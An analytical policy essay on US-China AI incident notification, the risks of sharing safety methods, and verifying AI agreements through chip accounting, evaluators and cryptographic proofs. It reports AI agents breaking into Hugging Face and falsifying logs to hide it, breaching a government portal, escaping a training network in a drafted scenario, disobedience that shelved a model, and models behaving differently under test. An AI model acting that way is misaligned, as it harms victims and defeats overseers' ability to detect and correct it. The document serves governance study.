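Several of these facts are sensitive. The route shows how capable the model is, since an agent that combined three unknown software flaws is a much better hacker than one that guessed a password. It also exposes the flaws, and hospitals and ministries in the sender's country may run the same software. The failed safeguard reveals the developer's lapse, which a rival can use to embarrass the company or look for a way into its network. A complete report can therefore raise the racing fear by revealing the model's capability and, at least at first,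 the safety fear by revealing the lapse.

Victims may still need the report. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, says the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A victim whose logs may have been falsified can't fully trust them, so the developer's records may be the best available. Australia has since said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

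The developer may also be slow to find out that its own agents caused an incident. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing could have demanded an explanation from Washington four days before OpenAI had one.

### The US-China record since 2024

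The US and China held dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi reached an understanding about nuclear weapons, but accounts of it differ. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control and to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) mentions only human control of the decision. Only the broader promise would rule out an AI system that sorted radar warnings for a human commander.

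On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He had just met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), chip export controls were not part of the proposal. Excluding them removed the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks, but left Beijing's main complaint unaddressed.

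The White House announced an agreement after the presidents' summit later that week. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would hold a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for incidents. Nobody explained what kind of incident would justify using it. China's Foreign Ministry said it was willing to keep talking, but its spokesman also insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

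The first session took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the dialogue senior sponsors and regular meetings, but it could also make an emergency channel depend on trade relations. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* notes.

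Bessent said in a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's own summary of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. The understanding is therefore weak evidence of what China has accepted.

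The meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have settled how the incident channel would work. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report from the day of the summit, said the details were expected within days. The meeting also does not seem to have counted as the November round of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that round as set for that month, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives the date as 27 November. By 4 December there was no sign in the press that the session had taken place or produced anything. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

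### Who reports, and when

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, officials can pass on only what companies choose to tell them. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, sees the private sector's absence from the American proposal as a weakness.

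Mandatory incident reporting might find support in China. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, opposes American calls for a slowdown but has suggested requiring incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover the recent attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but Chan's probably would not. Triolo's would exclude the recent breach of the Australian portal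 because it happened in a third country, although Chinese officials would surely want to know what an American agent can do to a government website.

A low threshold for reporting incidents gives each side more evidence about the other's safety, but a long series of notices also shows how quickly the other's agents are improving, much as dated threshold labels do. Too many trivial notices could also make an important one easy to miss.

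Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. These need different messages, because a country reporting an accident has to explain what its own developer did, while a country reporting an attack by criminals has to help find them and may not be at fault. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

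Agreed levels could settle much of this in advance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing recommends named contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, and he thinks such a system can work without strategic trust. One possible scale, for illustration, has three levels:

- Level 1: an agent contacts a foreign system without permission but does no damage. Technical staff send a notice within a week.
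- Level 2: an agent enters a government system or critical infrastructure. Duty officers send a notice within hours of learning about it.
- Level 3: harm is continuing, or nobody can stop the agent. Political leaders speak at once.

Each level of the scale depends on what happened to the victim, so neither government has to reveal how a model works to classify an incident. Both would have to practise using the scale. A better classification would not help if one side did not answer, as in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

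Triolo also thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The governments could agree to limit who reads the notices and to use them only for responding to incidents. Neither could fully check that the other was complying, so a sender should assume that the recipient's intelligence service will read everything.

### A first notice, drafted

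Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a training network and enters a Chinese provincial government's health portal. The company stops it after four hours and tells American officials, who send this notice:

> This is a Level 2 incident. Between 02:10 and 06:15 UTC today, an AI agent belonging to a US company entered the portal named below without authorisation. Neither the company nor the US government instructed it to do so. The company has stopped the agent and is checking for other copies. The agent read patient records, and we do not yet know whether it changed any. It used the accounts and network addresses listed below. Please preserve your logs, disable those accounts and turn off the portal's password-reset page. We will send a second notice within 24 hours, with what we know about the cause. Our duty officer will answer questions at any time.

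The sender tells the victim where the weakness is, so that the victim can fix it, but leaves out the company and model names, the model's test scores, the training task and the steps the agent took to find the weakness. If many organisations use the affected software, the sender should tell its maintainer at the same time.

The effects in the table are estimates, and they assume that Chinese officials believe the notice.

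| Choice in the first notice | Racing fear | Safety fear |
|---|---|---|
| Say that nobody ordered the intrusion | Falls, because the agent was not a weapon in use | Rises at first, because the company lost control of it |
| List the accounts, addresses and times | Changes little, since the victim could find most of them | Falls, because the victim can contain the damage |
| Say how to close the route, but not how the agent found it | Rises less than it would after a full account | Falls, if the advice works |
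| Withhold the model's name and scores | Rises less, unless officials suspect a secret model | May stay high, because other copies could do the same |
| Promise a second notice by a fixed time | Changes little | Falls if it arrives, and rises if it doesn't |

A notice is more believable if it arrives before the victim complains. A caught spy would also claim that an intrusion was an accident, but would seldom disclose an operation that the victim might never have found. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Chinese officials who learn of the intrusion initially think there is a 30% chance it was deliberate. They expect a prompt notice after 60% of accidents and 5% of deliberate operations. A prompt notice would lower their estimate to 0.3 × 0.05 ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 3%, while the lack of one would raise it to about 50%.

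Without a domestic reporting duty, American officials might learn of so few accidents in time that a prompt notice follows only 10% of them. A notice would then lower the belief only to about 18%, and silence would leave it at 31%, almost where it began. A reporting duty therefore makes a notice more reassuring and silence more suspicious. That suspicion is unfair to a developer that takes a week to discover what its agents did, as OpenAI did. So the channel should carry questions as well as warnings, and a government should be able to reply "we are checking" before it knows the answer.

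### Four risks in sharing safety methods

A safety method might prevent many accidents, rather than help with only the one described in an incident notice. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working on such methods with a rival. The work may advance the most capable AI systems worldwide, including in harmful ways. It may improve the rival's strategic capabilities more than the sharer's. It may expose secrets outside AI. For example, estimating what a cyberattack would do to a country's infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Finally, it may give a malicious partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

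They judge four areas of research against these risks and find the first two in the table easier to share. They don't conclude that rivals should avoid the other two.

| Area | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | It confirms claims about a system and seldom improves the system | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware, and a backdoor could let a cheat pass |
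| Protocols and best practices | They write down what both sides already know, and nobody has to touch the other's models | A state may push standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computing power | High-level testing software reveals little, and partners can watch a shared system for signs of a rival's progress | The same resources can train dangerous models |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased content involve few secrets | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it, and joint tests may require access to the model |

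A tester who shares a better way to measure a dangerous ability may also be sharing a way to produce it. For example, testers found that a model solved many more problems if they told it to "think step by step", and developers have since built that instruction into some models. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

Bessent's proposed exchange on testing before release covers both an easier subject, protocols, and a harder one, evaluation methods. Officials could discuss protocols such as when developers should test, who should see the results and what should stop a release. Discussing how to find a model's maximum skill at cyberattack would mean sharing evaluation methods. If the agenda kept the two subjects apart, officials could start discussing protocols without waiting for agreement on evaluation methods.

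### When a safer model is also a more useful one

Some safety techniques also improve performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, an example Bucknall and colleagues give. States may therefore struggle to keep safety research separate from research that improves performance, although Shoker and colleagues hoped they could.

In the usual version, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores predict people's choices through this formula:

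P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

People should prefer an answer that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score well. If people prefer a refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse, and if they prefer working code over broken code, it learns to write working code. Because the procedure is the same in both cases, a state that received it to train models to refuse dangerous requests could also use it to make them write better code or follow military orders more reliably. Developers have already published this technique, so explaining it to a rival would reveal little, but explaining a new method that could also be used for both purposes would reveal more.

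A safety method can also help a rival compete in the race without making its models more capable. For example, a fix for the disobedience that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would let a foreign developer release a similar model it would otherwise have withheld. Bucknall and colleagues include this in their first risk because safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment.

### Locks for the other side's bombs

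Supporters of sharing can point to permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs for these devices with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who rely on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and early links were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

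On this account, Washington shared basic designs, but not finished locks or the codes to its own locks. The episode is good evidence that a government will sometimes try to make a bitter rival safer out of self-interest. It would be evidence that sharing worked only if Soviet engineers had used the designs and Soviet weapons had become safer as a result.

The comparison suits some AI methods better than others. Training from human feedback can make a model more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Standards for guarding weights and systems that watch an agent and stop it when it misbehaves are closer to a lock. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperating on evaluations of such supervision systems avoids the main risks of evaluating models together. But many AI safety methods may be harder to explain than an early permissive action link. If a monitor works only because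 its designers know how a particular model was trained, they can't explain it fully without describing the training.

### Whether to make a rival safer

American officials have reasons to refuse to share. Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. An official who believes it would see sharing a safety method as giving more help to companies that already take too much from American ones.

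The argument for sharing is that a careless rival can hurt everyone. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and shut down American hospitals, a containment method shared beforehand might have prevented this, even though America's lead would not. Whether this outweighs the argument against sharing depends partly on how much the sharing state fears losing the race.

A simple calculation in the style of the race models shows this. Count a disaster as a loss of 1 and a safe victory by the rival as a loss of η, the enmity from those models. Let q be the chance that the rival wins, a the risk of disaster if the sharing state wins, and b the risk if the rival wins. The sharing state's expected loss is:

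(1 − q) × a + q × [b + (1 − b) × η]

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a is 10%, q is 30%, and a shared method would cut b from 20% to 10%. With an enmity of 0.2, sharing is worthwhile unless it raises the rival's chance of winning above about 43%. With an enmity of 0.8, the limit is about 31%, so almost any help to the rival in the race outweighs the gain in safety. Two officials who agree on every technical fact can therefore disagree about sharing because they judge the enmity differently.

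The calculation leaves out disasters caused by the loser, and including them would strengthen the case for sharing. It also assumes that the rival doesn't offset the extra safety by taking more risks. A developer with a better way to contain its agents might train riskier ones or spend less on other precautions. If b therefore stays at 20%, the sharing state gains nothing, and any help it has given the rival in the race leaves it worse off.

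A cautious government could therefore start by sharing fixes for actual incidents, such as a fix for the network filter that an agent got past. The rival can apply such a fix without learning how the model was trained. The government could then share standards for protecting weights, as long as neither side had to describe its own defences. It should hold back new training methods, and techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, until it has estimated how much more capable and how much safer they would make the rival's models.

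## Verifying claims without exposing progress

A government that reports an incident, announces a pause or publishes a test result needs its rival to believe it. The evidence that would prove its claim, such as training logs or a tour of the data centre, may also show the rival how to catch up or where to strike. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for a century, and political scientists have a fairly precise account of when it prevents agreement.

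### Why rivals refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often refuse to let rivals inspect their arms. Arms races are expensive, so both sides would gain from a deal that saved money and left the balance of power unchanged. People usually blame the lack of such deals on the fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

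In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Under a deal, the first state receives a reward for not arming and loses it if the monitor catches it cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, it complies when

[λ + t × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the reward at stake, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. λ appears on the left because success also reveals the cheating. The transparency requirement is the minimum t that satisfies the condition.

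The monitoring state also learns things it could use in a war or an arms race, such as where the other state's defences are weak. If it learns enough, it will do better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it knows. The security requirement is therefore a maximum on t, the level of monitoring. When the minimum t required is above this maximum, no level of monitoring satisfies both states and they make no agreement.

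As a hypothetical example, suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 2. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 6 and an expected penalty of 2 + 8t, where t is the detection rate, so monitoring must catch at least 50% of attempts to deter it. Suppose also that the deal is worth 60 to the monitoring state, while exploiting what it has learned is worth 52 + 20t. That state would rather exploit if the detection rate is above 40%, so there is no deal, because deterring cheating requires at least 50%.

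A designer can close this gap from either side. An instrument that gives away half as much military information for the same detection rate changes 52 + 20t to 52 + 10t, which raises the ceiling to 80%. A limit on equipment that cuts a secret project's chance of success to 15% lowers the floor to about 29%. Either change alone makes a deal possible. So would satellites good enough to catch half of all attempts, because the monitored state wouldn't have to admit anyone. (The example treats the two limits as separate. In the full model they interact, since inspections that make an attack cheaper also shrink what the two sides save by avoiding one.)

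Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. The monitored state could accept perfect monitoring at no risk, and the monitor would see any violation as soon as it began.

### The historical evidence

Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end those programmes. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also guarded Saddam. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing this danger. Senior American officials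 took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government that sees a rival refuse access to a data centre could make the same mistake.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies could count the hulls and nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft limits would have required inspections, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections because it feared they would reveal how small its stocks of war material had become. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". A country that is behind in AI might refuse inspection for the same reason.

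The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, is the clearest evidence that verification technique matters. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials later decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second round, they proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that some violations could go undetected, but they judged the verification good enough.

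These cases support the mechanism, though they can't show how often it is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Other things also changed between the two rounds of INF talks, including the Soviet leader. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can itself lead adversaries to make agreements, some with intensive verification. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 would also fit that explanation.

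### Whether superintelligence is an exception

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this account but think a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could survive a worse tradeoff. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it risks a war with a frightened rival, loss of control over the system, and the end of democracy in the country that wins. A rational state would therefore rather stay out of the race as long as its rival did too.

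They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is holding back. Verification could miss a great deal and still give that much confidence. States would also accept exposing some secrets, because the agreement is worth so much to them.

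The conclusion depends heavily on the lowest payoff. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first and regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If a state gets −20 instead of 0 for holding back alone, it needs about 72% confidence that its rival will also hold back, and verification has to be much better. If a government expects to control the system and values winning alone above 10, no amount of confidence will make it hold back. Officials who think the danger is exaggerated are in that position, and the Chinese delegates at the 2024 talks may have been among them.

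Katzke and Futerman also expect the ban to have a mild tradeoff, based on the reasoning in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). A technology is easier to control if inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and if the economy and the armed forces don't depend on it widely. AI in general meets neither condition. A superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would be relying on a system that didn't yet exist. But the leading developers now train their most capable models in the same facilities as their commercial products, so an inspector would have to tell a forbidden training run from one for the next version of a chatbot. The US military has also bought access to those products. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training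 across many sites, or needed much less computing power.

### Three nuclear precedents

After the INF Treaty, negotiators kept looking for ways to let inspectors check compliance without learning much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty capped the resolution of ordinary cameras at about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's design. The host could examine the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, and all members could obtain copies of the pictures.

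The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1974 treaty to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's scientists bring instruments to a test at its own site. They compared readings from a cable buried near the bomb, which the shock wave crushed, with readings from distant seismometers. Both sides could see how far each method erred on a real explosion before they had to rely on it, and the treaty entered into force two years later.

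Warheads pose a harder problem, since the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals its design. Engineers have built detectors that sit behind an information barrier. Each one measures the contents of a sealed container, compares them with agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or a red light. The host worries that the device might secretly record more, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One answer is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart. Laboratories have demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty has yet relied on one.

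In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reports that the strongest widely used verification systems for nuclear nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans had no known major failures, though undetected violations wouldn't appear in this record. Weaker early versions did fail. Inspectors who focused on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb before 1991. Baker's main lesson is to start with an incomplete system and strengthen it later, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

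Good instruments haven't been enough to preserve the treaties. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that governments have abandoned the INF and Open Skies treaties, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, objects that Washington is usually reluctant to act on the violations it finds because it wants to protect the process. In the compliance formula, a violation that brings no response is equivalent to an undetected one.

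AI lacks several features that these methods relied on. A missile is one object in one place, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Training runs produce no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test, which instruments can detect on other continents. Detectors can look for plutonium in a warhead, but no physical property distinguishes a dangerous model, and developers keep changing their models after inspection. Like nuclear technology, though, AI needs large, specialised equipment. The leading models require thousands of advanced chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of power. Most verification proposals therefore start with the chips.

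### Four techniques for AI

The table shows what each technique could prove to a rival and what it would give away, assuming that it works as planned.

| Technique | What it could prove | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator who reports only a conclusion | A particular model met an agreed standard | The evaluator learns the scores, and the rival learns which side of the line the model is on |
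| Evaluator embedded in the company | The company's account of its training, incidents and safeguards is accurate | The evaluator sees much of what employees see, and the rival sees the public report |
| Accounting for chips and training runs | The declared chips did the declared work and little else | The size and location of data centres, and perhaps the timing of large runs |
| Cryptographic proof | A stated computation produced a stated result | Very little beyond the statement |

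**Outside evaluators.** The two governments agree on a test and a passing standard. The developer then publishes a hash of the model's weights, which is a short string computed from the file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and the file can't be reconstructed from the hash. In a sealed facility, an evaluator tests the model that matches the hash and signs a statement that it passed or failed. This statement serves the same purpose as the device's green or red light. Later, an inspector can check that the model in use has the same hash.

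The developer can cheat by training the model to behave well in tests or by withholding a stronger one. The hash confirms which model the evaluator tested, but every update needs a new test. Even if the developer doesn't cheat, the test may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose long before the final version, so checks on that version could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that some of the worst risks come from models that a company is already using internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

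Outside testing of frontier models is already a mature service for companies and their customers, but it is untried as evidence for a rival state. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle eliminate the tradeoff, provided both sides believe that it is impartial and that neither can infiltrate it. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections is a good reason to doubt the second condition. A team with members from both countries might be easier to trust than an American or British one, but each member could be a spy.

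**Embedded evaluators.** To address late testing, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes embedding evaluators in the company. The company would state its safety claims, and the evaluators would try to verify or falsify each one and report publicly. For example, the company might claim that automated monitors watch every agent it runs, and the evaluators could check this by reading logs and interviewing staff. A foreign reader of the report would learn whether the claim was true without seeing the logs.

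Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team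 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its own risk assessments. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that METR's six people will have to leave much of the laboratory unexamined.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the choices good but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*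 (2026). One of them reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them.

To a Chinese official, this is still a voluntary arrangement between American companies and assessors those companies chose. It could ease the official's worries about carelessness, especially if METR publishes findings that embarrass Anthropic. It does much less to ease worries about the race, because the evaluators assess risk and nobody has asked them to certify how fast the company is moving.

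**Accounting for chips and training runs.** The fullest plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who divide the work into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared ones, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. A procedure might run as follows:

1. Each state declares its large AI data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors visit to count the chips.
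2. The operator keeps a record of each large training run, including saved copies of the model at regular intervals, and gives the inspectors hashes of those files.
3. The inspectors pick some intervals at random. A small computing cluster that both sides trust repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and checks that the result matches.
4. The inspectors add up the computing power that the verified work needed and compare it with what the chips could have done.

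Because the intervals are chosen at random, repeating a small number of them is likely to expose a large falsification. If the operator has falsified 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 randomly chosen ones will expose it about 95% of the time. If it has falsified only 1%, the chance falls to about 45%.

The last step is harder. A power meter outside the building gives some indication of how hard the chips are working without revealing anything about the model, but the inspector sees only the total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls the chips' clock speeds, the number formats and the idle equipment. Suppose a meter reads 10 megawatts, and the operator claims that cooling and idle equipment take 2, leaving 8 for the declared work. If the overhead is really 1, and the chips do 10% more work per megawatt than claimed, the operator can hide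 extra calculations equal to about 24% of what it declared. The meter also can't show that the declared work ran at all, so the repeated training is necessary.

Another method is to record the data that enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link to the outside world that sends the inspectors only hashes of the data. The operator keeps the original data, and a separate trusted cluster later replays it. If the operator alters a stored file, its hash will no longer match. The design does not cover the replay or the judgement of whether the work was legal. It also records only traffic on the outer network, though further devices could record the traffic between chips.

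None of this machinery is ready. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification, three of them technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. They conclude that operators will probably be able to get around all three until researchers make substantial progress, and that many of the devices don't yet exist. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. States could start these soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to stop its people from talking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections reveal enough to verify compliance (the floor) but risk revealing more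 than a state can safely show (the ceiling), because people walking through a data centre see more than a meter records.

**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer might use one to prove that the model with a certain hash scored above 90% on an agreed test. The developer would translate the whole calculation of the score from the questions and weights into a list of equations. Software would then produce a short proof that the developer knows numbers that satisfy every equation, including weights that match the hash. An inspector could check the proof quickly without learning the weights or the exact score. In principle, the same method works for training, with equations covering each update to the weights.

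A simpler check shows why the operator must not know the inspector's question in advance. Much of an AI chip's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. The inspector can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and see whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. One such check misses a wrong answer at most half the time, and 20 independent checks miss it less than once in a million. But according to *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), if the operator knows r in advance, there is no limit to the errors it can hide. Chips also round their results, so the inspector has to allow small differences. On one Nvidia chip, the allowance was 0.1% of the output at 16-bit precision and 0.5% at 8-bit, and a cheating operator can hide errors within that margin.

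Cryptographic proofs reveal the least information of the four techniques, but they are the furthest from use on frontier models because producing a proof takes many times more computing than the work it describes. They also prove only the stated claim. Even a perfect proof about one training run is no evidence about whether the developer carried out another elsewhere, so a proof has to be combined with a count of the chips.

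### A kept limit and a safe model

If all of this worked, a rival could confirm that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power. The rival still wouldn't know whether the model was safe, because a better training method might produce a dangerous model from the same amount of computing. Baker and colleagues note that verification can establish that a model used fewer than X operations or scored below Y on a test, but somebody else has to work out whether X and Y are the right limits.

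The gap between what a proof shows and what a rival wants to know is widest for tests. A zero-knowledge proof can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model passed a test, even if the test is poor. A proof that Mythos Preview at first failed the UK institute's Cooling Tower simulation would have been valid, but misleading about what a newer version could do. A proof also can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it notices a test, because the proof shows only what the model answered.

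This suggests using different techniques for different fears. Someone worried about the race mostly wants to know quantities, such as how many chips a rival has and whether it kept to an agreed pace. Accounting can provide these without defining safety. Someone worried about accidents needs a judgement about tests, procedures and people, which can come from embedded evaluators but not from equations. A treaty that promised safety but verified only computing power would make its members overconfident.

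### When better security hides progress

Governments can already check on each other's AI programmes without consent by spying on them. Stronger protection of model weights would make theft harder, but it would also deprive rivals of much of what they learn this way.

Barnett and Scher (2025) examine this conflict most directly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI. In one future they consider, each country holds back because the others would sabotage any project that went too far. This standoff largely requires security strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from stealing models, but weak enough for governments to see and disrupt each other's work. They are unsure whether such a level of security exists or whether the standoff would last.

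Its stability depends on breakout time, the time a country would need to advance in secret beyond what its rivals will tolerate. The rivals have to notice and respond before that time runs out. Suppose breakout takes six months, a response takes two, and inspectors visit monthly with an independent 50% chance of noticing each time. Four visits come early enough for a response, so the chance of catching the project in time is about 94%. If automated AI research cuts breakout to three months, only one visit comes early enough, and the chance falls to 50%. Barnett and Scher note that systems able to automate research could make breakout very short even for a country with few chips. Countries might then have to delete their strongest models, which would be difficult to verify.

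They suggest that agreed monitoring could restore some of the lost visibility, and cite Open Skies flights as a precedent. They also propose that governments start tracking AI chips before anyone has built a secret data centre, and agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

Inspection could best replace espionage when a government wants to know about physical quantities. A large building and its power lines remain visible even when the weights are guarded, and an official count of chips is probably more accurate than a spy's estimate. Inspection is much worse at revealing new training methods, which might exist only in a few researchers' notes. Inspectors also can't report what a leader plans to do with an advantage, though spies sometimes can.

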